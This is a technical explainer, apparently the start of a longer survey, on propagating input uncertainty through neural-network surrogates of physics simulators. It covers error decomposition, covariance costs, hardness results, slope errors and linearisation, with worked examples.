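# Uncertainty propagation through neural-network surrogates

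## What makes up the prediction error of a neural-network surrogate?

A neural-network surrogate is a trained network that stands in for something slow or expensive, usually a computer simulation and sometimes a physical test. Engineers call the slow computer model the simulator. It might be a finite-element code, which cuts a part into small pieces and solves for the stress in each, or a code that solves the equations of fluid flow. A single run is often feasible, but finding out how the answer varies over all the inputs the real object might have takes a great many runs. For biomechanics, Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, put the time for one output at hours, days or even weeks, and the number of outputs needed for reliable statistics at thousands to millions.

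A neural-network surrogate is a fast function fitted to a simulator's results on a manageable set of inputs and then used in place of the simulator. Both the surrogate and the inputs given to it will be somewhat wrong. Most methods for handling uncertain inputs deal with only part of the resulting error, so it helps to identify all of its components first.

### A network in place of a flow simulator

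In *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Encoder-Decoder Networks for Surrogate Modeling and Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhu and Zabaras (2018) trained a neural network to predict how fluid moves through rock whose permeability (how easily fluid passes through it) varies from place to place. Their simulator solves Darcy's law, under which fluid flows down the pressure gradient at a speed proportional to the local permeability. The domain is a square with an injection well in one corner and a production well in the opposite corner. The input is a 65 × 65 grid of permeability values, 4,225 numbers in all, which can be treated as a grey-scale image. The output is three more images of the same size, one for pressure and two for the components of velocity. They trained the network on between 32 and 1,024 simulator runs, depending on the experiment, and then ran it on 10,000 new permeability fields to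 find the spread of pressures and velocities.

The network is convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, plus a constant. For one input image $X$ and a kernel $W$ the output at position $(u,v)$ is

$$Y_{u,v} = b + \sum_{i,j} W_{i,j}\, X_{u+i,\,v+j}$$

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so it has far fewer weights to learn than a fully connected layer. The first layer in Zhu and Zabaras's network has 48 kernels of 7 × 7 weights, or 2,352 weights in total. A layer of the same size that connected every input point to every output point would need about 208 million. The whole network has 241,164 parameters.

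A convolution is linear apart from its constant term, and a stack of linear operations is still linear. The network therefore applies a nonlinear function between convolutions. The common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This nonlinearity lets the network represent curved relationships, but it also makes uncertainty harder to propagate.

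Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs lie close to the simulator's, in this case by minimising the average squared difference plus a small penalty on large weights. The weights then stay fixed. The training target is the simulator's output, not measurements of actual rock. With reasonably small training sets, the network reached an R² above 0.9 on new cases, where 1 means a perfect match to the simulator.

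In *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials*, Fourel, Devianne and colleagues (2026) trained a larger surrogate of this type on three-dimensional images of concrete. The images have up to 256 points along each side, and each point is either stone or cement paste. The network returns 36 numbers per point, enough to reconstruct the local strain under any load in the elastic range. Its mean absolute error was 1.118%, and it ran about 8.7 times faster than the solver it replaced.

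### Inputs that nobody knows exactly

Input uncertainty is doubt about the inputs' true values. It can come from measurement error, manufacturing tolerances, or natural variation, as in the rock. The standard way to express it is a probability distribution over the inputs, which has a mean (the average value) and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the quantity itself.

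With several inputs, we also need to specify how they vary together. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to be high at the same time. A covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of inputs, with the variances on the diagonal. In the rock example, the correlation (covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1) of the log-permeability is about 0.86 between neighbouring grid points and under 0.01 between points half the width of the square apart. The covariance matrix for all 4,225 points has nearly 18 million entries, and this size is a practical problem for image-like inputs.

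Propagation means working out the distribution of a model's output from the distribution of its inputs. Tripathy and Bilionis (2018), in *Deep UQ*, set the task out as a matter of integrals. If the input $x$ has probability density $p(x)$ and the model is $f$, then the output's mean and variance are

$$\mu = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx, \qquad \sigma^2 = \int \big(f(x)-\mu\big)^2 p(x)\,dx$$

The mean and variance are defined for the simulator, but computing their integrals would take too many simulator runs. A surrogate therefore replaces the simulator, and the computed mean and variance describe the surrogate's outputs instead of the simulator's.

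A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, and it can be built from a mean and a variance. If the distribution is Gaussian, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations gives a 95% interval. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval, so a 95% interval that contains the true value 60% of the time has a coverage of 60%. Zhu and Zabaras computed intervals for held-out simulator runs and counted how many contained the true value. A later section covers this basic check in more detail.

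### Three gaps between the prediction and the truth

Write $r(x)$ for the real value of the quantity when the true input is $x$, $s(x)$ for the simulator's answer, and $f(x)$ for the surrogate's. The user does not have $x$, only an observed input $x_{\text{obs}}$. The prediction error is then the real value minus what the surrogate returns for the observed input, and adding and subtracting two terms splits it:

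$$r(x) - f(x_{\text{obs}}) = \underbrace{r(x)-s(x)}_{\text{simulator discrepancy}} + \underbrace{s(x)-f(x)}_{\text{residual error}} + \underbrace{f(x)-f(x_{\text{obs}})}_{\text{input error}}$$

This is an identity and needs no assumptions.

**Simulator discrepancy** is the error that remains when the simulator gets exactly the right input. It includes error from missing physics and numerical error from the mesh. The concrete example shows how easy it is to overlook. Fourel and colleagues could not resolve stones smaller than 5% of the domain, so they blended these into the cement paste, and they modelled only elastic behaviour. Both choices are sensible, but the 1.118% is the network's error relative to a solver that makes those simplifications, and its error relative to a real block of concrete could be larger.

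**Residual error** is the part of the simulator's output that the surrogate fails to reproduce. It is the only one of the three that can be measured at will, by running the simulator on new inputs and comparing the results. However, a low average error can hide large errors on extreme inputs. Wade and Teferra (2026), in *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, tested several networks on a heat-conduction problem with a strongly varying heat source. In one of their data sets, the peak temperature averaged 758 K but reached 1,109 K in the most extreme of 2,000 samples. The worst prediction errors were about ten times the mean error and came from samples where the networks had to extrapolate beyond their training data. By contrast, halving the mesh spacing changed the simulator's solution by only about 0.16% on average. Engineers often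 care about extreme cases, and a low average error on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate for them.

**Input error** is the change in the surrogate's output when the observed input replaces the true one. Propagation through a fixed network estimates only the spread of this term. It passes a distribution of plausible true inputs around the observed one through $f$ to get a distribution for $f(x)$. If the calculation is exact, a 95% interval from that distribution will contain $f(x)$ 95% of the time, but it may contain $r(x)$ far less often because the calculation uses neither $s$ nor $r$.

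When the network learns from measurements and there is no simulator, the first two gaps merge into one. Thompson and McCrory (2026) give an example in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, where a small network trained on 124 samples estimates the health of lithium-ion cells from two electrical coefficients.

Experimental data alone cannot separate surrogate error from physics error and measurement error. One of the methods in *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026) fits a correction to the difference between a surrogate's predictions and experimental data, and that correction includes all three errors. Separating them requires extra simulator runs at the same inputs.

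### Doubt about the network itself

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which function the network should have learned, and it arises because limited training data don't fully determine that function. Many different weight settings would fit 128 simulator runs about equally well but give different predictions for a new input. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026) represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the target function given the training runs. It warns that results from a surrogate can be biased and overconfident if the analysis doesn't account for the surrogate's imperfections.

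In the three-way split, model uncertainty belongs with the residual error. The residual error at a given input is a definite number that a simulator run would reveal. Model uncertainty is an estimate, made without that run, of how large the error might be, and it covers only some of the causes. *A Discrete Neural Operator with Adaptive Sampling for Surrogate Modeling* (2025) divides the error of a neural surrogate into a statistical part, due to finite training data, and an approximation part, due to the limited capacity of the network. More data reduces the statistical part. But if every candidate network is too small to reproduce a sharp jump in pressure, they will all miss it in much the same way, and their agreement will make the error look small.

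Suppose now that the weights $W$ and the inputs $X$ are both uncertain, and independent of each other. The law of total variance says how the two combine:

$$\text{Var}\, f = E_W\big[\text{Var}_X\, f\big] + \text{Var}_W\big[E_X\, f\big]$$

Over the whole input distribution, each plausible network's outputs have a mean and a variance. The first term is the average of those variances over the networks, and the second is the variance of those means. To prove this, we write each output's deviation from the overall mean as its deviation from its own network's mean plus that mean's deviation from the overall mean. When we square this sum and average, the cross term is zero because each network's outputs average to that network's mean.

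Zhu and Zabaras did the calculation in this form, using 20 versions of their network and the 10,000 permeability fields. Bayesian networks and ensembles, covered later, are ways to obtain a sensible set of versions. With one fixed network, the second term is zero and the first is that network's own variance, so the usual propagation result is a special case in which $W$ has a single possible value.

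The two terms do not correspond exactly to input uncertainty and model uncertainty, because the first term can also include disagreement between networks. In an invented example, two networks, $f = X$ and $f = 3X$, are equally plausible, and the input $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Both networks have a mean output of 0, so the second term is 0. Their output variances are 1 and 9, so the first term is the average, 5. The networks disagree about the slope but not about the mean output, so all of their disagreement goes into the first term.

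### How the parts add up

The variances of independent errors add, so the largest error dominates the total. In another invented example, a surrogate predicts a pressure, and the simulator discrepancy, residual error and input error are independent, Gaussian and centred on zero, with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1 bar. The total variance is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 bar², which gives a standard deviation of 3.7 bar.

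| Change | Total standard deviation (bar) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 |
| Halve the input error (1 to 0.5) | 3.6 |
| Halve the residual error (2 to 1) | 3.3 |
| Halve the simulator discrepancy (3 to 1.5) | 2.7 |

Better sensors would hardly help here, and neither would a better propagation method, since even a perfect one would return the same standard deviation of 1 bar. A nominal 95% interval of plus or minus 1.96 bar based on that figure would contain the true value about 40% of the time.

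If the two values are swapped, so that the input error is 3 bar and the simulator discrepancy is 1 bar, the same procedure gives an interval three times as wide, with a coverage of about 88%, moderately below 95%. Whether propagation alone is good enough therefore depends on the relative sizes of the three errors, which propagation does not reveal.

Real errors are often not this simple. If the simulator always reads 3 bar too low, correcting the offset is better than widening the interval. The errors may also be related. An unusual input can fall outside the surrogate's training range, where its residual error grows, and Wade and Teferra's results suggest that this is common in the tails. Adding the variances as if the errors were independent can then underestimate the total variance.

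### Why anyone propagates through a fixed network

Propagating input uncertainties through a fixed network needs some defence. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, a review from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) object that this ignores the uncertainty in the model's parameters, and that the two uncertainties need to be combined. Andrew Thompson co-wrote that review, but in their 2026 paper he and McCrory propagate through a fixed network and state that they leave out the contribution from training.

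Thompson and McCrory offer two reasons for propagating uncertainty through the model as it stands. First, a tester may have only black-box access, with no training data and no way to retrain the model, so no other approach is feasible. Second, it allows sensitivity analysis. The tester sets the variance of one input to zero and propagates again, and the drop in output variance measures how much that input contributed. An engineer can use this to decide which input to measure more precisely.

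Wade and Teferra point out that many published test problems treat a material coefficient such as thermal conductivity as the uncertain input, although solutions tend to respond much less to such coefficients than to heat sources or boundary conditions. A propagation method that does well on one of those problems may have had little uncertainty to propagate. A ranking of inputs computed from the surrogate holds for the simulator only if the surrogate has learned roughly the right slopes, which a low average output error does not guarantee.

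## Why is it hard to push input uncertainty through a trained convolutional network?

The convolutions themselves cause no trouble. Each output is a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, and such a sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian. Tzelepis and Patras (2021), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the rule for a single output. If the inputs under the kernel have means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the kernel has weights $w$ and constant $b$, then

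$$\text{mean} = w^\top \mu + b, \qquad \text{variance} = w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

Both formulas are exact and also cover average pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its mean. If every layer were like these, propagation would just be matrix multiplication. The difficulties come from the nonlinear layers, the size of the matrices, and what the user doesn't know about the network and its inputs.

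### What ReLU does to a Gaussian

If a feature (one of the numbers inside the network) is Gaussian with mean zero, ReLU moves half of its probability to exactly zero and leaves the other half as the right side of the bell curve. A mean and a variance no longer fully describe the result. The next section gives formulas for the mean and variance after a ReLU, but the layer that follows still receives a non-Gaussian distribution.

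The distortion may not matter much, because the next convolution adds up many of these lopsided features, and a sum of many weakly related quantities is close to Gaussian even when the individual quantities are not. This is the main argument for treating every layer as Gaussian. It is weaker when a few features dominate the sum or when the features are strongly correlated. Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023) avoid the assumption in *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks* by propagating a mixture of several Gaussians, which can represent more complicated shapes.

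Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, construct a small network on which their own layer-by-layer Gaussian method fails. The network uses a step function, which returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, in place of ReLU. The first layer outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean and variance are both 1. The second layer outputs a constant $\alpha$ if it receives more than 3, and 0 otherwise. The true output is always 0, because the second layer never receives more than 2. But a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so the method gives a mean output of $0.023\alpha$ and a standard deviation of $0.15\alpha$, even though it computes the first layer's mean and variance exactly. Both errors grow without limit as $\alpha$ increases. Real surrogates are rarely this extreme, but modeling anything with a threshold,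 such as a material that yields, pushes them in this direction.

### Billions of covariances

An input image of 256 by 256 points has 65,536 values, so its covariance matrix has about 4.3 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take up 17 GB, or about half that if the software uses the matrix's symmetry. Hidden layers have larger covariance matrices because they hold many feature maps. A layer with 48 maps at full resolution has about 3.1 million features, and its covariance matrix has nearly 10 trillion entries, or about 40 TB. For three-dimensional images like the concrete cubes of Fourel and colleagues, which have 256 points on a side, the input's covariance matrix alone has about 280 trillion entries.

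Computing time grows as well. Kuang and Lin note that evaluating a fully connected layer takes time proportional to the square of the number of neurons, while updating the covariance matrix takes time proportional to the cube. Convolutions need less computation because each output depends on only a few inputs. With a 3 × 3 kernel and one feature map, the update for a 256 × 256 image takes about 77 billion multiplications. A modern graphics processor can handle that many, so memory is a tighter limit than computing time.

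If the errors at different input points are independent, the input's covariance matrix is zero off the diagonal, so only its 65,536 variances need to be stored. This independence at the input does not justify keeping only the variances in later layers.

### Features that share the same noise

Storing only variances misses the correlations that convolutions create. Two neighbouring 3 × 3 windows share six of their nine input points. If the kernel averages its inputs and the input errors are independent, the two outputs have a correlation of 6/9, or about 0.67. After one such layer each feature is correlated with up to 24 neighbours, and after ten layers with up to 1,680.

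Tzelepis and Patras treat every feature as independent, which lets them propagate variances with an ordinary convolution using squared weights. This can make the estimated uncertainty too small or too large. Suppose each input point has an independent error with standard deviation 1. After two 3 × 3 averaging layers, the true standard deviation is 0.235, but treating the first layer's outputs as independent gives 0.111. If the second layer instead subtracts one feature from its neighbour, the noise they share cancels, and the same assumption gives 0.47 when the true value is 0.27.

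Kuang and Lin give an example where the error has no limit. One noisy input $X$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, feeds $m$ hidden features that each copy it, and the output is the average of the copies:

$$Y = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Y_i, \qquad Y_i = X$$

The output is $X$, so its standard deviation is 1. A method that assumes the features are independent gives $1/\sqrt{m}$ instead. With 100 features that is 0.1, and a 95% interval based on it would contain the true value only about 16% of the time. The network has no nonlinearity, so the error comes entirely from ignoring the correlations between features.

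Ignoring even weak correlations between features can make the estimated spread much too small. If 100 features each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $0.01 + 0.99\rho$. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 0.1 under independence to 0.33. Kuang and Lin also found that assuming independence underestimated the spread in many of their tests on multi-layer networks.

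### What the hardness results rule out

Even with unlimited memory, there would be no general way to get an exact answer quickly. A ReLU network is linear within any region of inputs where each ReLU stays either on or off, so an exact calculation could handle the regions one by one and add up the results. But 20 ReLUs can have about a million on-off patterns, and each extra ReLU can double the number. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, write the exact output density as a single integral over all the inputs and outputs, but note that evaluating it may be intractable.

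Kuang and Lin state that computing a network's exact output distribution is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves a closely related result about measuring the share of inputs for which a network gives a forbidden output. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. For any 3-SAT problem, one can build a network that gives the forbidden output exactly when the input encodes a solution. Measuring the share of forbidden outputs exactly would therefore give the number of solutions. Counting the solutions is a #P-complete problem, and it is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists.

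The difficulty depends on the input distribution as well as the network. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing the average output of even a single logistic unit (a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve) is #P-hard when the inputs are discrete and uniformly distributed. With Gaussian inputs, the same average is easy to compute because the weighted sum is also Gaussian, which leaves only a one-dimensional integral.

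*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that a related problem, proving that a network's output never exceeds a limit anywhere in a box of inputs, stays hard when random noise is added to all the weights. This is evidence that, at least for that problem, the hard cases don't need finely tuned weights that training would never produce.

These theorems rule out a fast algorithm that is exact for every network. They don't show that any particular surrogate is hard, and they don't rule out good approximations. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) make the same point in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, then compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on output probabilities by splitting the input region into smaller pieces until the bounds are tight enough. Their method took 21 seconds on average on an aircraft collision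 avoidance benchmark, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Networks with one hidden layer are easier still, because Kuang and Lin give exact formulas for the mean and variance of their outputs under Gaussian inputs.

Approximations can be more accurate than sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of fully connected ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With four hidden layers, their mean squared error was around 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight layers, the most detailed version of their method did worse than sampling. The networks had random weights, and Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only in that case. This is a serious restriction for surrogates, which must be trained to be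 useful.

### Right outputs, wrong slopes

The obstacles so far concern the surrogate's output $f(X)$. Its spread can differ from that of the simulator's output $s(X)$, because the two outputs may change quite differently with the input even where their values are close.

For example, suppose the simulator is $s(x) = x$ and the surrogate is $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The surrogate's error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope at $x = 0$ is 11 instead of 1. Ordinary training penalises only errors in the output, so it does little to prevent ripples like this.

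Yang, Lu and Mou (2026), in *Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency*, measured the effect on five standard physics problems. They trained Fourier neural operators, which are related to convolutional networks but have kernels that can span the whole domain, on simulator outputs alone. For each test input, they compared the simulator's rate of change with the network's in randomly chosen directions. The table shows the results for the largest training set in each problem, with both errors relative to the true value.

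| Problem | Training runs | Error in output | Error in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (steepening waves) | 512 | 0.58% | 182% |
| Helmholtz (standing waves) | 1,024 | 2.09% | 12.2% |
| Nonlinear diffusion | 1,024 | 2.98% | 10.9% |
| Allen–Cahn (separating phases) | 2,048 | 0.27% | 10.8% |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | 2,048 | 0.26% | 0.50% |

The Burgers network predicts outputs very accurately, but its slope error is above the 100% that a network with no response to the input would have. The Navier–Stokes network does well on both, so you can't tell from a small output error whether the slopes are accurate. Increasing the number of training runs from 32 to 512 cut the Burgers network's output error by a factor of 30 but its slope error by only a factor of four.

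Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, call inaccurate sensitivity a central failure mode of networks trained only on outputs. An obvious remedy is to train on the simulator's slopes too. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) found that this reduced the slope error in every case it compared. But for a field with 65,536 inputs and as many outputs, the slopes of one simulator run form a table of 4.3 billion numbers, so Behroozi and colleagues train on random samples of its entries. Large errors can also remain. In the Burgers problem, the better of the two slope-training methods that Yang and colleagues tested still had an error of 74% with 512 runs.

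How much do wrong slopes matter for propagation? That depends on how wide the input uncertainty is. Standard deviations obey a triangle inequality, so for any input distribution $X$

$$\big|\,\text{sd}\,f(X) - \text{sd}\,s(X)\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{E\big[(f(X)-s(X))^2\big]}$$

The right-hand side is the surrogate's root-mean-square error over the plausible inputs. In the example with the ripple, when the input standard deviation is 0.1, sampling gives an output standard deviation of 0.1002, and the true value is 0.1. Linearisation, which replaces the network with a straight line that has the network's slope at $x = 0$, gives 1.1 there. If the input standard deviation is only 0.0001, sampling gives about 0.0011 at the same point, which is eleven times too large, and so does every other accurate propagation method. So a small surrogate error ensures an accurate output uncertainty only when the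 input uncertainty moves the output by much more than that error, which is less likely when the sensors are precise.

The inequality also requires the output error to be small on the inputs used in propagation, which can differ from the training inputs. *Neural Operator Surrogates for Landweber Iteration in Solving Inverse Problems* (2026) reports that a DeepONet surrogate had a slope error of 1.52% along the directions used in training. The error was 30% for the response of a weighted sum of the outputs to each input value separately, and smoothing that response in space reduced the error to 1.30%. The 30% error probably arose because the training inputs were smooth fields, so the data held almost no information about what happens when one grid point changes and its neighbours don't. Independent sensor noise causes this kind of change.

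### Clean simulations, noisy measurements

Most surrogates learn from simulator runs whose inputs are known exactly, but in use they often receive measurements. Monchot and colleagues note that when the inputs come from physical sensors, such as cameras, input uncertainty is often a major part of output uncertainty.

*Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout* (2025) tests two surrogates that simulate a two-dimensional flow step by step. One is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then expands it again, and the other is a Fourier neural operator. Versions trained without noise performed poorly on test inputs with added Gaussian noise, and versions trained on noisy data did better. A later section covers training with noise.

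Noise can also make a stated interval less reliable. *Forecasting Without Full Identification* (2026) studies surrogates for a model of blood-clot growth that forecast from measurements of clot size. The forecast error of one neural surrogate rose from 0.031 with clean measurements to 0.055 with 1% noise and 0.125 with 5% noise. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because noisy measurements contain less information and even a perfect surrogate would forecast worse from them. Intervals calibrated on clean data were meant to contain the truth 90% of the time, but noise reduced their coverage from 91% to 86%. Recalibrating on data with the same noise restored 90% coverage but not the lost accuracy.

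Another difficulty is sampling realistic input fields. Suppose the true field is smooth and the sensor adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ at every point. The plausible true fields are smooth ones that pass near the measured values, and sampling them requires a model of how smooth the field is as well as the size of the sensor's error. The obvious procedure is to add fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the measured field many times and run the surrogate on each result, but this samples the wrong fields. The measurement already contains noise, so each new field differs from the truth by noise of variance $2\sigma^2$. These fields are rougher than the measurement and much rougher than anything in the training set.

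### When the input covariance is itself a guess

Every method discussed so far needs the input's covariance matrix, which in practice has to be estimated or assumed. Zhu and Zabaras knew it in their flow problem because they generated the permeability fields themselves. An engineer working with real rock or a real casting might have only 100 measured fields. A covariance matrix estimated directly from those has at most 99 independent directions of variation out of 65,536, so it assigns no uncertainty to the rest. Engineers usually avoid this by assuming that the covariance has a simple form with a few adjustable parameters.

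Pled, Desceliers and Zhang (2020), in *A robust solution of a statistical inverse problem in multiscale computational mechanics*, dealt with a smaller version of this problem. They trained a network on simulations to infer the parameters of a material model from a few summary quantities, such as how much the strain varies across a sample, and then applied it to measurements of beef bone. They didn't know the distribution of the measurement errors, so they used the maximum-entropy principle to choose the least committal distribution consistent with what they knew. They then checked how the network's output changed with the assumed level of input uncertainty. This approach is sensible for a handful of inputs, but when the input is a whole field, the assumed relationship between errors at different points can matter more than the level of uncertainty.

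The usual summary of that relation is the correlation length, the distance over which errors stay similar. Take a 256 × 256 field in which every point has the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose the correlation between two points falls off as $e^{-d/\ell}$, where $d$ is the horizontal plus the vertical distance in grid points and $\ell$ is the correlation length. If the output is the average of the field, its standard deviation is:

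| Correlation length $\ell$ | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.004 σ |
| 4 | 0.031 σ |
| 16 | 0.117 σ |
| 64 | 0.377 σ |

The errors at individual points are equally large in every row, but they cancel less as $\ell$ grows. The field behaves roughly like a set of independent patches, each $2\ell$ points wide. There are about 1,024 patches with $\ell = 4$ and only 64 with $\ell = 16$, so the average is about four times as uncertain with $\ell = 16$. An engineer who assumes $\ell = 4$ when it is actually 16 will report a 95% interval that contains the true value about 39% of the time, even with a perfect surrogate and exact propagation.

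Assuming a long correlation length is not always the cautious choice. If the output depends on the difference between two neighbouring points, as a local gradient does, its standard deviation is 0.67σ with $\ell = 4$ and 0.35σ with $\ell = 16$, so the longer length gives the narrower interval. A surrogate that predicts both an average flow rate and a local peak stress may need a different cautious assumption for each output. Running the propagation at several plausible correlation lengths and reporting the widest interval for each output is crude, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumed length.

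## Can the output uncertainty be calculated by formula?

Exact formulas exist for a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. For deeper networks, every practical formula is an approximation, and most are versions of linearisation or moment matching. Linearisation uses the network's slopes at the mean input and ignores how they change elsewhere. Moment matching works one layer at a time, matching the mean and covariance of each layer's output. Linearisation takes far less computation and works well when the network is nearly linear over the range of plausible inputs.

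### Keeping only the slopes

Linearisation replaces the network near the mean input $\mu$ with the straight-line function that has the same value and slopes there:

$$f(x) \approx f(\mu) + J\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. Linear functions transform covariance matrices exactly, so if the input has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

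$$\text{mean}(y) \approx f(\mu), \qquad \text{Cov}(y) \approx J\,\Sigma\,J^\top$$

These two formulas hold for any input distribution with that mean and covariance. If the input is Gaussian, the linearised output is Gaussian too.

The slopes come from the chain rule. At a given input, each ReLU is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. Put the ones and zeros of layer $k$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D_k$. A network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and output weights $A$ then has

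$$J = A\,D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2\, D_1 W_1$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, multiplies this product from the left and returns one row of $J$ per pass.

In an invented example, a network has two inputs, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and two ReLU units. At the mean, the first unit receives $x_1 + 2x_2 = 3$ and is on, while the second receives $x_1 - x_2 - 1 = -1$ and is off. The output is twice the first unit plus three times the second. Only the first unit contributes, so the output's slopes with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 4. With independent input errors, the output variance is 0.01 × (4 + 16) = 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.45. A correlation of 0.5 between the inputs raises the standard deviation to 0.53, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.35. The formula is almost exact here because, with independent errors, the second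 unit's input would have to rise by seven standard deviations to switch the unit on.

*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) points out that this calculation needs only the Jacobian of the whole network, so there is no need to store the large covariance matrices of the hidden layers. Computing $J$ takes about as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. A surrogate that turns a 256 × 256 image into one number, such as a peak stress, needs a single backward pass, while one that returns another image of that size needs 65,536 passes. If the input errors are smooth, a few dozen patterns may account for nearly all of their variation. When these patterns are the columns of a matrix $L$, so that $\Sigma \approx LL^\top$, the output covariance is approximately $(JL)(JL)^\top$, and each column of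 $JL$ takes one pass.

Any error in the network's slopes carries over into the formula's result. The Burgers surrogate described earlier has a slope error of 182%, so it would give a bad answer for small input errors no matter how carefully the algebra was done.

### How far the straight line reaches

Diamzon and Venturi tested linearisation on networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does. Such a network is piecewise linear, so linearisation is exact until the noise pushes some unit's input across zero. Their networks had 1, 5 or 20 fully connected layers of 64 units. They trained each on a million examples to turn one curve into another, both given at 31 points. They then added independent uniform noise between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ to every input point and compared the formula with 100,000 samples. Uniform noise has variance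 $\beta^2/3$, so the formula for the variance of one output is $\beta^2/3$ times the sum of that output's squared slopes with respect to the inputs.

The formula's means, variances and covariances stayed accurate even with heavy noise. At $\beta = 1.5$, six of the ten listed correlations between pairs of output points agreed with sampling to two decimals. The other four, which all involved the same output point, were off by 0.02 to 0.05. The formula was a little less accurate for the shape of the distribution. From $\beta = 1$ upwards, some sampled outputs had heavier tails than the formula gave. Results were similar for networks with 1 layer and 20 layers.

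They attribute this accuracy to cancelling errors. Each unit that the noise switches on or off introduces an error, and these errors tend to cancel when the next layer adds many of them up. To support this, they plot the distribution of the error at $\beta = 1.5$ and find that it concentrates around zero as the number of layers grows. They conclude that linearisation suits deep networks best.

The moments are better evidence than the explanation. The formula for the plotted error includes only the mismatch from units that switch in the last layer. It leaves out errors from earlier layers that reach the output through the last layer's slopes, so it is hard to tell how much of the shrinkage with depth is real. The test problem is also easy, since the operator the networks learned involves only the first and second powers of the input. Finally, the networks were fully connected. There may be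 less cancellation in a convolutional network, where each unit adds up fewer features and neighbouring features are strongly correlated.

Kuang and Lin give an example with a function that bends more, $Y = \sin(X)$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The slope at 0 is 1, so linearisation gives an output variance of $\sigma^2$. The exact variance is $(1 - e^{-2\sigma^2})/2$, which never exceeds one half.

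| Input standard deviation | Linearised variance | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.50 |

Linearisation can also underestimate the uncertainty. If the mean of $X$ is $\pi/2$, at the top of the sine wave, the slope is zero and linearisation gives an output variance of zero. With an input standard deviation of 1, the exact variance is 0.20. The user cannot detect either failure from the linearised result alone. A simple precaution is to recompute the slopes at a few plausible inputs and see whether they change much.

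Errors of this kind build up in surrogates that advance a simulation step by step, because each output becomes the next input. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, extend the linearised formula to this case and to uncertain weights. For one step with independent input and weight errors, the two contributions add:

$$\text{Cov}(y) \approx J_x \Sigma_x J_x^\top + J_\theta \Sigma_\theta J_\theta^\top$$

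Here $J_\theta$ holds the slopes with respect to the weights. After that step the state depends on the uncertain weights, so the method also tracks the covariance between them. In tests on two chaotic systems, the three-variable Lorenz model and an equation for irregular waves, carrying a single Gaussian forward became unstable over many steps. A version that follows a cloud of particles and redraws it along the way stayed stable.

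### One ReLU unit, worked out

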